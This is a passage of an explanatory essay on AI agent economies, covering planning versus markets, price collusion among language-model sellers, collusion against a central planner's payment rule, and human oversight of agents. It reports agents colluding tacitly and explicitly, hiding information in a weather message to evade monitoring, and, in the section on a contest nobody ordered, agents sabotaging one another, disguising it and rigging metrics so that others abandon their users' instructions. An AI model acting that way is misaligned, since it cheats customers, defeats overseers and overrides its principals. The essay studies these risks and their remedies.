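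These instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, and they didn't run at a speed people could play. The choice of model had a much clearer effect on how the agents worked together. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but only a small fraction made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work.

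This is weak evidence against central planning. If every game is bad, it is hard to tell whether one way of organising the work was better than another. The chief executive ran on the same model as its staff and had no better idea of what makes a game fun. A planner needs good information and some way to make others follow the plan, which the title of chief executive alone does not provide. A fairer test would use a project with a measurable result that the agents can sometimes achieve.

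Anthropic compared two ways of organising AI agents to search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. In one, agents worked separately on parts of the code that the researchers had assigned to them. In the other, 45 agents chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. With the Mythos Preview model, the assigned agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the self-organised group found 266 using 27 million.

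That is about 310,000 tokens per flaw for the assigned agents and 102,000 for the group. However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the assigned agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so a company that cared about security would benefit from using both methods.

The self-organised agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being told to. This gives some support to Hayek's view that people on the spot find opportunities a planner would miss. But the agents shared a goal and didn't buy or sell anything, so the result supports local choice more than markets. The work was also easy to divide, because one agent's failure to find a flaw didn't hold up the others.

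### Four agents with part of the facts

Another of Anthropic's experiments bears more directly on the dispute about scattered knowledge. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but some agents also had private facts that favored the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

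This result strongly supports central planning, since moving all the facts to one place solved the problem. But the researchers moved the facts themselves, without errors or any effort from the agents. In a real company, the agents would have to report to the planner, and these same agents had often failed to mention what only they knew, or to insist on it once the others agreed with one another. They might also leave it out of a report unless the planner knew what to ask for.

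The experiment also had no market. In a market, an agent with private evidence that a candidate was good could bid more for that candidate without having to persuade anyone. It is an open question whether these models would give their own evidence enough weight to bid on it. Mythos 5's much better score suggests that the weakness may shrink as models improve.

### A planner that won every time

The clearest result in favor of planning comes from *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, which simulated whole economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. The simulation used no language models. Its firms and planner followed fixed rules, so the study tests those rules and not how AI agents behave.

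The planner estimated what people wanted, with an average error of about 3%, and used Leontief's equation to calculate how much each industry should produce. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten periods. A second market had steadier prices and more protection against shortages. A scoring program then combined 11 kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss, where lower is better.

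| | Average loss in ten simulated economies | Essential demand left unmet in a fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 8% |
| Market with extra protection | 0.27 | 67% |
| Ordinary market | 0.31 | 78% |

The planner also won in five other economies and under every weighting the program tried for the 11 failures. A search for conditions where the planner would lose found none, though it took only 18 steps in each type of economy.

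Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero, the study's author, argues that these results don't show planning is better, because the design favours the planner. The program assigned each firm to an industry at random. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 industries, or 40.7%, had no firm, close to the average of about 59 expected when 140 firms are scattered at random over 150 industries. No firm could move into an empty industry, however high the price rose. In a market, profits from shortages are the main thing supposed to attract producers, but here they had no effect. The planner could set production in every industry without paying to build anything.

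Fernández Salguero lists other advantages the planner had. It gave priority to essential goods, which the scoring program weighted heavily, while neither market had emergency reserves or rationing. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so testing could not reveal any.

The simulation's scoring also counted goods used up in production as available to final users. In the earlier example, steel mills used 30 of the 100 units of electricity, but the scoring would have counted all 100. The simulation also let firms in the markets produce goods without buying the materials that went into them, which may have helped the markets instead.

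The study also tested whether agents would exaggerate their needs. Exaggerating didn't benefit them, but the planner already had an audit of each agent's needs that was usually close to the truth and that nobody could corrupt. With audits that accurate, a planner would hardly need the agents' reports.

The planner won in all 100 additional simulated economies, with an average loss of 0.13 against 0.29 and 0.33 for the two alternatives, but those economies had the same flaws. Fernández Salguero proposes a version in which both sides need the same materials, firms can enter new industries, the planner pays for new factories, and either side can keep reserves. He expects the planner to win less often. Until someone runs that version, the study mainly shows that a computer can handle the equations and that giving priority to essential goods protects them in a crisis.

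### Fixed goods and missing surprises

The studies mostly compare different things, so their results can't be added up to find a winner.

| Study | What it compares | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and Imas | Barter, a planner, IOUs and an exchange | A common currency and a central place to trade | Prices didn't move, and the essay doesn't describe the planner |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Free negotiation and central matching | Central matching with rules that reward honesty | Ten agents, fixed preferences and no prices |
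| Struski and colleagues | Models and people in the same kind of auction | Caution about using human market rules for AI agents | A limit on turns that the agents didn't know |
| Anthropic, job queue | Nothing, since there was only one arrangement | The need for some rule when capacity is scarce | No price or planner to compare it with |
| Anthropic, game building | Teams with and without a chief executive | Little either way | Every game was bad |
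| *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* | A planner and two simulated markets | Priority for essential goods in a crisis | Many industries had no firms, and none could enter |

The strongest pattern is that agents do badly when they have to organise themselves from scratch. They didn't invent money, they flooded the queue, and they often settled for poor matches. A well-designed central service helped in both the exchange study and the matching study. But both services leave agents free to decide what to ask for, so these results support a mixed system more than a planner who assigns everything.

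None of these studies could settle the older dispute, because their goods and wants were fixed from the start. The experimenters had to list who wanted what before they could measure success. A planner could in principle use that list, but the studies didn't test whether anyone could compile one outside an experiment. Fixing the goods also removed much of what markets are meant to be good at, since nobody could start making something new, close a workshop that was losing money or find a cheaper substitute for cheese.

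The experiments also leave out some of planning's advantages. When nothing takes years to build, a planner gains little by coordinating a power station with the factories that will use it. An economy with ten agents also has no national emergencies, in which speed might matter more than finding the exact price.

An experiment called Economy of Minds goes a little further by having agents do real work. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute. They worked on mathematics, finance, scientific research and chip design, and on several tasks a group of limited agents beat a more powerful system working alone. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes agents that all run on the same unchanging model and differ only in their instructions. Each agent's bid is fixed, so the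 economy adapts mostly by changing which agents are in it.

That is closer to the competition Hayek described, in which new firms replace unsuccessful ones. But a single model working alone isn't a planner, so a comparison is still needed with an orchestrator that has the same agents and budget and can also replace the agents that do poorly.

A better experiment would give the planner and the market the same agents and let both add new products. Halfway through, the researchers could remove a material and change what some customers want, without announcing either change. They would then measure how long each mechanism took to detect the changes and what the customers lost in the meantime. Ideally, the customers would be people spending their own money, since simulated customers have only the preferences written into their instructions.

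## Which mechanism is easiest to rig?

Most of those experiments measured how well agents trade when each pursues its own goal. But agents that meet repeatedly may earn more by working together at someone else's expense. Collusion is coordination among supposed competitors that leaves customers or the whole system worse off. It is explicit if the competitors agree to it, as when two hotels promise each other to charge at least $200 a night. It is tacit if they promise nothing but each keeps its price high because it expects the other to do the same.

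### When a high price can last

Suppose three sellers offer identical GPU-hours that cost $4 each to provide, and buyers will take 120 hours a day at any price up to $10. If all three charge $10, they share a daily profit of $720, or $240 each. A seller that charges $9.99 instead wins every customer and earns almost $720 that day. If the others then cut their prices to $4 for good, nobody makes a profit again.

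Whether cheating pays depends on how much the seller cares about the future. Economists measure this with δ (delta), the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. If δ is 0.9, tomorrow's dollar is worth 90 cents today and the following day's is worth 81 cents. Earning $240 every day is then worth 240 + 240δ + 240δ² and so on, which adds up to 240/(1 − δ). Holding the price is at least as good as cheating if

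240/(1 − δ) ≥ 720

which requires a δ of at least two-thirds. With n equal sellers, each gets 1/n of the profit, and the same steps give

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Adding sellers makes collusion harder because each has a smaller share to lose in a price war and more to gain by cheating.

AI agents may meet this condition more easily than people do. An agent told to maximise long-run profit has no quarterly sales bonus to make it favour short-term gains. How often sellers change prices matters even more. If sellers discount future profits by 10% a year and change prices once a year, δ is about 0.91, enough to keep 11 of them colluding. With daily price changes, δ rises to about 0.9997, enough for more than 3,800.

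Agents built on the same model are also likely to pick the same price without discussing it. But their similarity can also hurt them. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does better by cooperating but each player gains by betraying the others, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

Rivals must also notice a price cut before they can punish it. If they have only a 50% chance of spotting each cut, the threshold for the three sellers of GPU-hours rises from 0.67 to 0.8, according to a formula in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

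All of this shows only that a high price can last once sellers have reached it. The theory doesn't predict which of the many possible outcomes real agents will reach, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, so finding out takes experiments.

### Matching to the penny

In a pricing game that Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for the goods they sold, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche.

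The agents had no direct way to communicate, but they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, since competition also pushes identical goods towards a single price. The markup over the wholesale cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

Economists had already seen tacit collusion in much simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues (2020) used Q-learning programs, which try out prices and learn which ones earn the most over time. Pairs of them learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to punish a rival's price cut and then return to the high price, a pattern that Lee (2026) calls the signature of tacit collusion in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Sceptics doubted that firms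 would use such programs, because the programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds but couldn't talk to each other. They were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They still charged more than the competitive price.

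The wording of the instructions affected how far prices were above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the game to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. The effect was smaller for agents with the profit-focused instructions, possibly because they were already avoiding price wars. In a revised version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

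### Replications and failures

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, found the same effect with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Brazilian model, Sabiá-3. In their market, two competing sellers should charge $6 and a cartel $8. The agents settled above the competitive price without communicating. When they could talk, some voiced concerns about collusion.

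Keppo and colleagues used a small version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test how easily the effect breaks down. Patient agents had a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, while impatient ones gave no weight to future rounds.

| Sellers | Price | Reported markup over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
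| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The last two rows overstate how much extra sellers help. All the percentages use $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but that price should fall with more sellers. For the same demand, Lee calculates a competitive price of $1.33 with four sellers, so the four agents charged about 23% above that. The same calculation gives about $1.31 for five sellers and a markup of about 15%. The three agents charged exactly what a monopolist would have.

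The five agents never settled on a common price, even though their δ of 0.95 was well above the 0.8 that the simple formula requires. They were patient enough to collude but couldn't coordinate, which the formula doesn't account for.

Real markets will mix models from different companies, and many people hope that this will prevent collusion. Lee tested the idea with four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% with DeepSeek's model. With GPT-5 nano they captured none, but customers were no better off, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

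On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets where every seller ran the same model. The market with one seller running each model was less collusive, but adding Gemini to a market tended to raise prices, because its prices started high and stayed high. Gemini didn't profit much from this. The Claude and DeepSeek agents priced a few cents below it and earned more. A regulator that looked for the firm with the highest profits would miss the one that pushed prices up.

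How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues tested agents selling identical goods, so the cheaper seller won every customer. Agents that read the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Those that read summaries of their own results and updated only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

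Lee cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, though it concerns older software. In a study of German petrol stations, margins in places with two competitors rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Rigging a negotiation

Bargaining agents have no posted price to match, so they usually have to communicate in order to collude. They can do this through the same channel they use to negotiate trades.

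In the GPU example, C owned five hours and sold them at $6.50 each, four to A and one to B. Suppose A and B agree beforehand that only A will negotiate. C won't accept less than $15 for all five hours, so A might get them for $20. A then resells one to B for $4.

| | Gain when A and B compete | Gain when they collude |
|---|---|---|
| A | $8.00 | $18.00 |
| B | $1.50 | $4.00 |
| C | $17.50 | $5.00 |

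The same agents get the hours and the total gain is still $27, so an efficiency check would find nothing wrong. But C has lost $12.50 and may not offer its hours next time.

Sellers can do something similar by dividing up customers. If two sellers each make only hopeless offers to the other's customers, every buyer appears to have a choice but really faces a monopolist. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, saw this kind of split in a small test where two Gemini agents decided how much of two products to make. When their instructions were about efficiency, each agent took over one product after two rounds, but when told to dominate the rival, they took five rounds to divide the market even partly.

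Some specialisation is useful. Lee describes an earlier experiment in which each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. That saves resources, but buyers no longer have a competitor to turn to if the remaining seller keeps the savings.

Colluding agents can also hide the payments between them. One agent could reward another for rigging a deal by paying it $12 too much for a bag of ping-pong balls, and nobody who read the two deals separately would see the connection. Reading the agents' messages may not reveal the collusion either. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather.

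The main protection against a ring of buyers is a buyer outside it. If another agent can reach C and offer $6 for an hour, A's low offer fails. Rings are therefore most dangerous when few agents want the goods, which is also when bargaining otherwise works best.

### Lying together to the planner

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, an agent acting alone does best by being honest, but the payments don't protect a planner from agents that lie together. In the earlier example, A pays $19 for its four GPU-hours, the value the other agents lose because A takes part. Without A, B and C would get all five hours, worth 8 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 4 = $27. With A, the others get only B's first hour, worth $8.

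Now suppose B reports that every hour after its first is worth nothing. B still gets one hour and still pays $6, because its own report doesn't affect its price. But the planner now calculates that without A the hours would be worth only 8 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = $22, so A pays $14. This saves A $5, which it can share with B.

C can join in by reporting zero for everything, and it loses nothing by doing so because it gets no hours anyway. If A also reports zero for its fifth hour, the planner collects no money.

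| Who lies | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $19 | $6 | $25 |
| B | $14 | $6 | $20 |
| B and C | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| A, B and C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In every row, A gets four hours and B gets one. The planner still finds the best allocation, so the result again looks fine to an outside observer.

This arrangement is more stable than a price cartel in one way. A cartel member can always earn more today by undercutting the others, but here no agent can gain by reporting honestly again, because it would get no extra hours and no lower payment. The weak point is A's promise to share the savings, which A could break once the planner has made its calculations. If the agents meet every day, B can respond by reporting honestly the next day.

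Planners that don't charge for resources face a simpler version of the problem, in which the agents can all exaggerate their needs together. A company that owns all the agents is at less risk, because money moving between them leaves it no richer or poorer. The risk is greatest when the planner serves agents with different owners.

### Is the planner a monopoly?

Defenders of markets make the more basic objection that the planner is a monopoly, even if nobody can fool it. Sellers in a market must collude to get rid of competition, but central planning has none to begin with. Someone who dislikes the plan can't take their business elsewhere, and anyone who gains control of the planner controls every price and quantity at once.

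Defenders of planning reply that monopolies do harm because they seek profit. The lamp shop in the earlier example sold one lamp at $90, although two other customers would have paid more than a lamp cost to make. A planner that maximised total value would have supplied all three customers. Lange's rule for how much factory managers should produce was meant to achieve the same result.

That reply holds only if the planner has a good goal. A cloud company that allocates computing time among its customers is a planner, but it works for its shareholders. A public planner might have a better goal, but the public would need a way to check that it was pursuing that goal and to replace it if it wasn't. When three sellers in a market collude, buyers are worse off, but a fourth seller can still enter.

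Which mechanism is easiest to rig therefore depends on whether the agents can make a deal. If they can't, posted prices are the most exposed, because rivals can see from them what to charge and who has cheated. If they can, the planner's payments may be the easiest target, since nobody is tempted to break the deal. Bargaining is harder to rig on a large scale, though a small group colluding in it is also harder to catch.

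### Remedies and what they cost

Sealed bids make cheating on a cartel harder to detect, because each seller sends its price privately to the buyer and rivals can't see an undercut. But in the GPU market with three sellers, a seller that suddenly sold nothing would guess that a rival had undercut it. Secrecy helps more when sales also go up and down for other reasons. It doesn't fully prevent collusion, because Fish and colleagues found similar collusion in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* reports that agents with a chat channel have also agreed to take turns winning auctions.

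Regulators could instead limit what sellers' agents see. In Keppo's experiment, hiding past prices from one of the two sellers cut the markup from 22% to 7%. But buyers need to see prices, and a seller can send an agent posing as a buyer. Delayed or summarised data would be more practical, though they would also slow the useful response to shortages, which Hayek admired in the price system.

Requiring a variety of models is a weaker remedy than it sounds, given Lee's results. Forbidding collusion in the instructions is easy, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. It worked for Keppo and colleagues with GPT-5 mini, but in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding after being told not to. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a written ban with outside enforcement in a market where firms choose quantities,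 and according to Lee, only enforcement reduced collusion.

Enforcing rules against collusion requires someone to recognise it from its results, which is much easier in an experiment than in a real market. Researchers know the competitive price because they set the demand themselves. A regulator who sees GPU-hours selling at $10 must first work out whether they cost $4 or $9 to supply.

For bargaining, the most useful step would be to look at all the payments between two agents together, so that the expensive ping-pong balls stand out. A planner can protect itself by setting a minimum price. If it refuses to sell any GPU-hour for less than $5, the three lying agents must pay $25 in total, compared with $27 if they are honest. But the planner has to know roughly what the hours are worth, because a minimum of $9 would leave three of the five hours unused.

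### What the law covers

Competition law deals with explicit collusion fairly well, whether or not software is involved. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. But tacit collusion is largely legal, partly because lawmakers assumed that people would find it hard to sustain.

Most recent legal action concerns a case in between, where competitors use the same pricing service. In the United States, the Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software used landlords' private data to set rents. Under a settlement it proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' private data when setting prices, and any private data used to train it would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms would not affect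 separate agents that watch one another's public prices.

California has gone further. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to the gasoline industry, quotes the new law. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. It prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. Someone who sues now only has to show that an agreement is plausible, without first ruling out that the firms acted independently.

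Two sellers whose agents run on the same language model might fit that definition. But the law also requires a conspiracy or coercion, and tacit collusion involves neither. Paul Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* quotes a legislative analysis saying that the law does not affect businesses that use their own pricing tools.

European law can reach somewhat further. In the Eturas case, firms that shared a booking system could be liable without an explicit agreement unless they publicly distanced themselves or reported the matter, according to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*. Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels* reports that the European Commission is conducting several investigations of algorithmic pricing. It is less clear whether the rules cover agents that collude on their own. The Commission's chief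 competition economist has said that the risk needs "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*.

The United Kingdom has the most direct way to deal with tacit collusion. The CMA says it can open a market investigation and fix problems caused by coordination without proving that the firms had any understanding, whereas the UK's ban on anticompetitive conduct requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. In March 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. That case is about a shared tool, so it won't test the market investigation power on independent agents.

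*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring firms to prove, before they use an agent, that it prices competitively in realistic simulations. The paper argues that reading an agent's reasoning cannot replace these tests, because its experiments made agents more collusive or more competitive and another model could not detect the change from their reasoning. Critics object that this would hold software to a stricter standard than human managers, who may legally watch a rival's prices and follow them. The paper replies that the law tolerates this in people only because they are bad at coordinating prices this way.

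A certificate would have to cover the agent's instructions and the information it sees, as well as the model. Fish and colleagues changed prices by rewriting a few lines of instructions, and Bichler and colleagues did so by changing what the agent could see. A seller could pass the test with one set-up and then switch to another, so the regulator would have to keep testing the agent that is setting prices.

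## What can humans see, stop and correct?

A regulator who has to keep testing pricing agents needs to see what the agents do, and so does a customer who suspects that an agent has cheated them. This kind of oversight depends on what record the agents leave, whether a person can understand it, where a person can step in, and what happens if the overseer makes a mistake or falls under someone else's control.

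Suppose the cooling fails at a data centre and only two of the five GPU-hours remain. The most valuable uses for them are A's first and second hours, worth $19 together. B, which had been getting one hour, now gets none. B's principal is a small laboratory that needed the hour to check test results, and its staff want to know why they lost it and whether anyone can give it back.

| | Market | Bargaining | Planner |
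|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One line per sale | A transcript per deal | Reports, weights and the plan |
| Hard to find out | Why the price rose | Which transcripts matter | Whether the weights are right |
| Ways to step in | Taxes, subsidies, caps, halts | Cancelling or changing single deals | Changing the plan or stopping it |
| If the overseer fails | A bad rule distorts every trade | Few people may notice | The whole plan goes wrong |

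### Reading the record

In the market, the price rises from $6.50 to about $8.50 and A buys both hours. Every sale is recorded with the same few facts, such as the time, buyer, quantity and price, so a regulator can easily add up a million sales. But the record doesn't show that B failed to buy, and it contains nothing about the cooling. Unlike Hayek's tin users, an investigator needs to know what caused the shortage. The laboratory also can't be told who decided that it should go without, because no one made that decision.

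Under bargaining, C had promised hours to both agents and now has to break some of those promises. The laboratory's staff could read C's conversation with their agent in a couple of minutes. But if a thousand agents each renegotiate with ten others, they produce 5,000 conversations. At 500 words each, one person would need about 167 hours to read them all. Reading a random sample of 50 would take less than two hours, but if ten of the 5,000 conversations were fraudulent, the sample would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

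The planner makes the whole decision in one place, so its log can hold every agent's reported values, the weight it gave each principal, and the resulting plan. An auditor can change one figure and rerun the planner to find, for example, that B's hour had to be worth more than $9 to displace A's second hour. This works well if the planner is an ordinary program. A language model might give a different answer when rerun, and its explanation of the original decision might not match how it reached it.

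But outsiders may never see the log. Hadfield and Koh point out that a regulator can test a finished car without knowing much about the factory, but to evaluate an advanced AI model, the regulator also needs information about its data and training, which companies keep secret. A cloud company's planner could therefore leave the fullest record of the three, with the least of it open to the public.

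### Permission that software can check

Payment companies are developing records that software can check before any money moves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, relies on signed permissions called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* says a checkout mandate proves to the seller that an agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. UCP's *ap2 mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, says the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

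A person who is present approves the final purchase. If they will be absent, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs a specific purchase that must fall within them. The laboratory might allow its agent to buy one GPU-hour today for at most $7. If the price rises to $8.50, the seller's software must reject any attempt to buy. The agent then has to ask for a higher limit, so a person learns of the shortage in time to act.

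AP2 requires ordinary code to do this checking, because it treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker. The consent screen must not depend on a language model either. Cryptographic codes link each mandate to the seller's signed description of the purchase, so an investigator can tell if someone has altered it. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the buyer and each company saw.

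A valid mandate proves that the agent had permission, but not that it chose well. With a limit of $10, the agent could pay $9.90 for an hour of computing time that another seller was offering for $8.50, and the payment would pass every check. The specification also doesn't define how one agent can hand its authority to another, or how long anyone must keep the records. If the laboratory's agent hired a second agent to find computing time, the records might cover only the first.

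Even when only one agent is involved, several parties can hold parts of the record. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that authorisation, payment and delivery may involve different parties at different times. It compares four protocols, which differ in who takes part and in what counts as proof of permission. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win. If so, investigators may have to piece together records in several formats. EMVCo, the body behind chip-card standards, is working on part of this problem by developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

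Mandates suit purchases at posted prices, where the amount and the seller are clear. In bargaining, they can record the final deal but not how the agents reached it. Albayaydh and Zhao tried to fill that gap with software that checks and logs every message before delivery and returns any that break the negotiation's rules. In talks over how to divide two goods, the checks made the results of two small Llama models more consistent but hardly changed the average result. Such software can catch an offer made after the deadline, but it can't detect that a seller is lying about its costs.

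A planner that moves hours among one company's agents makes no payments, so the company would have to build its own version of a mandate.

### What an agent knew and what it did

The laboratory may accept that C's agent had permission to charge $8.50 and still suspect it of exploiting the shortage. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) separates two kinds of proof that bear on this suspicion. One shows what information an agent had, and the other that it kept to the rule it had promised to follow.

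For example, a seller's agent promises to leave the buyer 20% of what an hour is worth, and the buyer's agent insists on keeping 20%. Their rules seem to match. But the seller's agent estimates that the hour is worth $10 to the buyer and asks for $8, while the buyer's agent estimates $9 and will pay at most $7.20. In general, they can trade only if

(1 − s) × S ≤ (1 − b) × B

where S and B are the seller's and buyer's estimates of the hour's value, s is the share the seller promises to leave, and b is the share the buyer demands.

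Proof of the information behind the $10 estimate might help here, by persuading the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule wouldn't help, because both agents can follow their rules and still fail to trade. But if the buyer's agent agrees about the value and suspects the seller's agent of ignoring the 20% rule, more evidence about the value won't help, and it needs proof that the seller's agent followed the rule as promised.

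A complete claim about a price also has to cover what the principal authorised. Xie multiplies the coverage of the authorisation, the data and the rule's execution, so evidence that covers 90% of each would cover only about 73% of the whole claim.

Proof can also give agents more freedom. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller that can't prove it is restrained sets whatever price it likes, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the value. Once the seller can prove that it follows a restrained rule, it does so, and the buyer demands only 5%. This leaves the seller about 29% better off, before paying for the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and nobody has yet tested it with real agents.

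Sellers may still offer too little proof, because they don't get all of what buyers save on checking. They may also offer too much of the wrong kind. C, for example, could pay for evidence that its high estimate was sincere, mainly to get buyers to accept a higher price. As Xie acknowledges, even complete proof can't show that a rule was fair, so the laboratory would still have to argue about whether 20% was enough.

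### A contest that nobody ordered

Anthropic tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and disguised what they were doing.

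Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended with one agent forcing the others out, or didn't end in the four hours allowed. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent had locked the others out before relenting.

Several Mythos 5 runs ended in a contest that the agents devised themselves. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the best version. The agent working in Rust, which expected to win, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

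It seems nobody authorised that bargain. Each user had asked for a particular language, and none had agreed to let a contest decide. A human lawyer can negotiate a settlement but normally needs the client's consent to accept one. The losing users would also have struggled to spot the problem afterwards, because in their messages the three agents appeared to be cooperating on an objective test. The motive appeared only in the private reasoning, which another company's agent would probably not share. Even an auditor who could read that reasoning might not find the motive there, as the attempts to detect collusion showed.

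The contest stopped the sabotage and may have picked the best language. But in many other runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. This was slower, but it left the choice to people who had a right to make it.

If one company employed all three users, a planner could have picked a language before any agent started work. If the users were independent, each could tell their agent in advance what the agent may concede, for example by allowing a contest only if a person approves the test. They could also bid for the right to choose the language, but then each agent would need permission to spend its user's money or to accept someone else's.

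### Who pays for the damage

Seeing what went wrong is of limited use if nobody has to correct it. Suppose C's agent sold the same GPU-hour to two buyers during the shortage, costing the laboratory $50,000. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold someone responsible.

The first is to require anyone who lets an agent make contracts to register it, with a named person or organisation legally accountable for all its actions. People and companies already have legal identities, without which they could hardly sue or borrow, but AI agents have no equivalent. Registration alone wouldn't settle who pays, because the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. A principal is also usually liable only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. If C's owner had told the agent only to "make as much money as you can", a court would struggle to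 decide where its authority ended. Written limits would make that easier.

The second is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize. That helps only if the agent has enough assets to cover the damage. An agent with $1,000 could cover only 2% of the laboratory's loss, so the law would probably also have to require insurance or a minimum balance.

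Both approaches assume that a single agent is to blame, but a shortage may have no single culprit. If a thousand agents each reserve a little extra computing time as a precaution, they may cause a shortage together even though none does much harm alone. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating such a coordinated group as one accountable entity, as the law treats a corporation. Someone would still have to decide which agents belonged to the group and how to divide the bill among them.

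Accountability also depends on what customers can find out about an agent's past conduct. Buyers can avoid an agent with a history of broken promises, which gives its owner a reason to fix it. But Hadfield and Koh question whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent forever. They cite research in which erasing some records improves results, partly because buyers otherwise tend to choose the few agents with long, favourable histories. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records.

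Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops secure sign-in standards, adds that a person must be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he also writes that agents can already negotiate and buy faster than a person could supervise. The laboratory might therefore withdraw its agent's authority too late to stop it from spending the money.

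### Taxes, caps and a stop button

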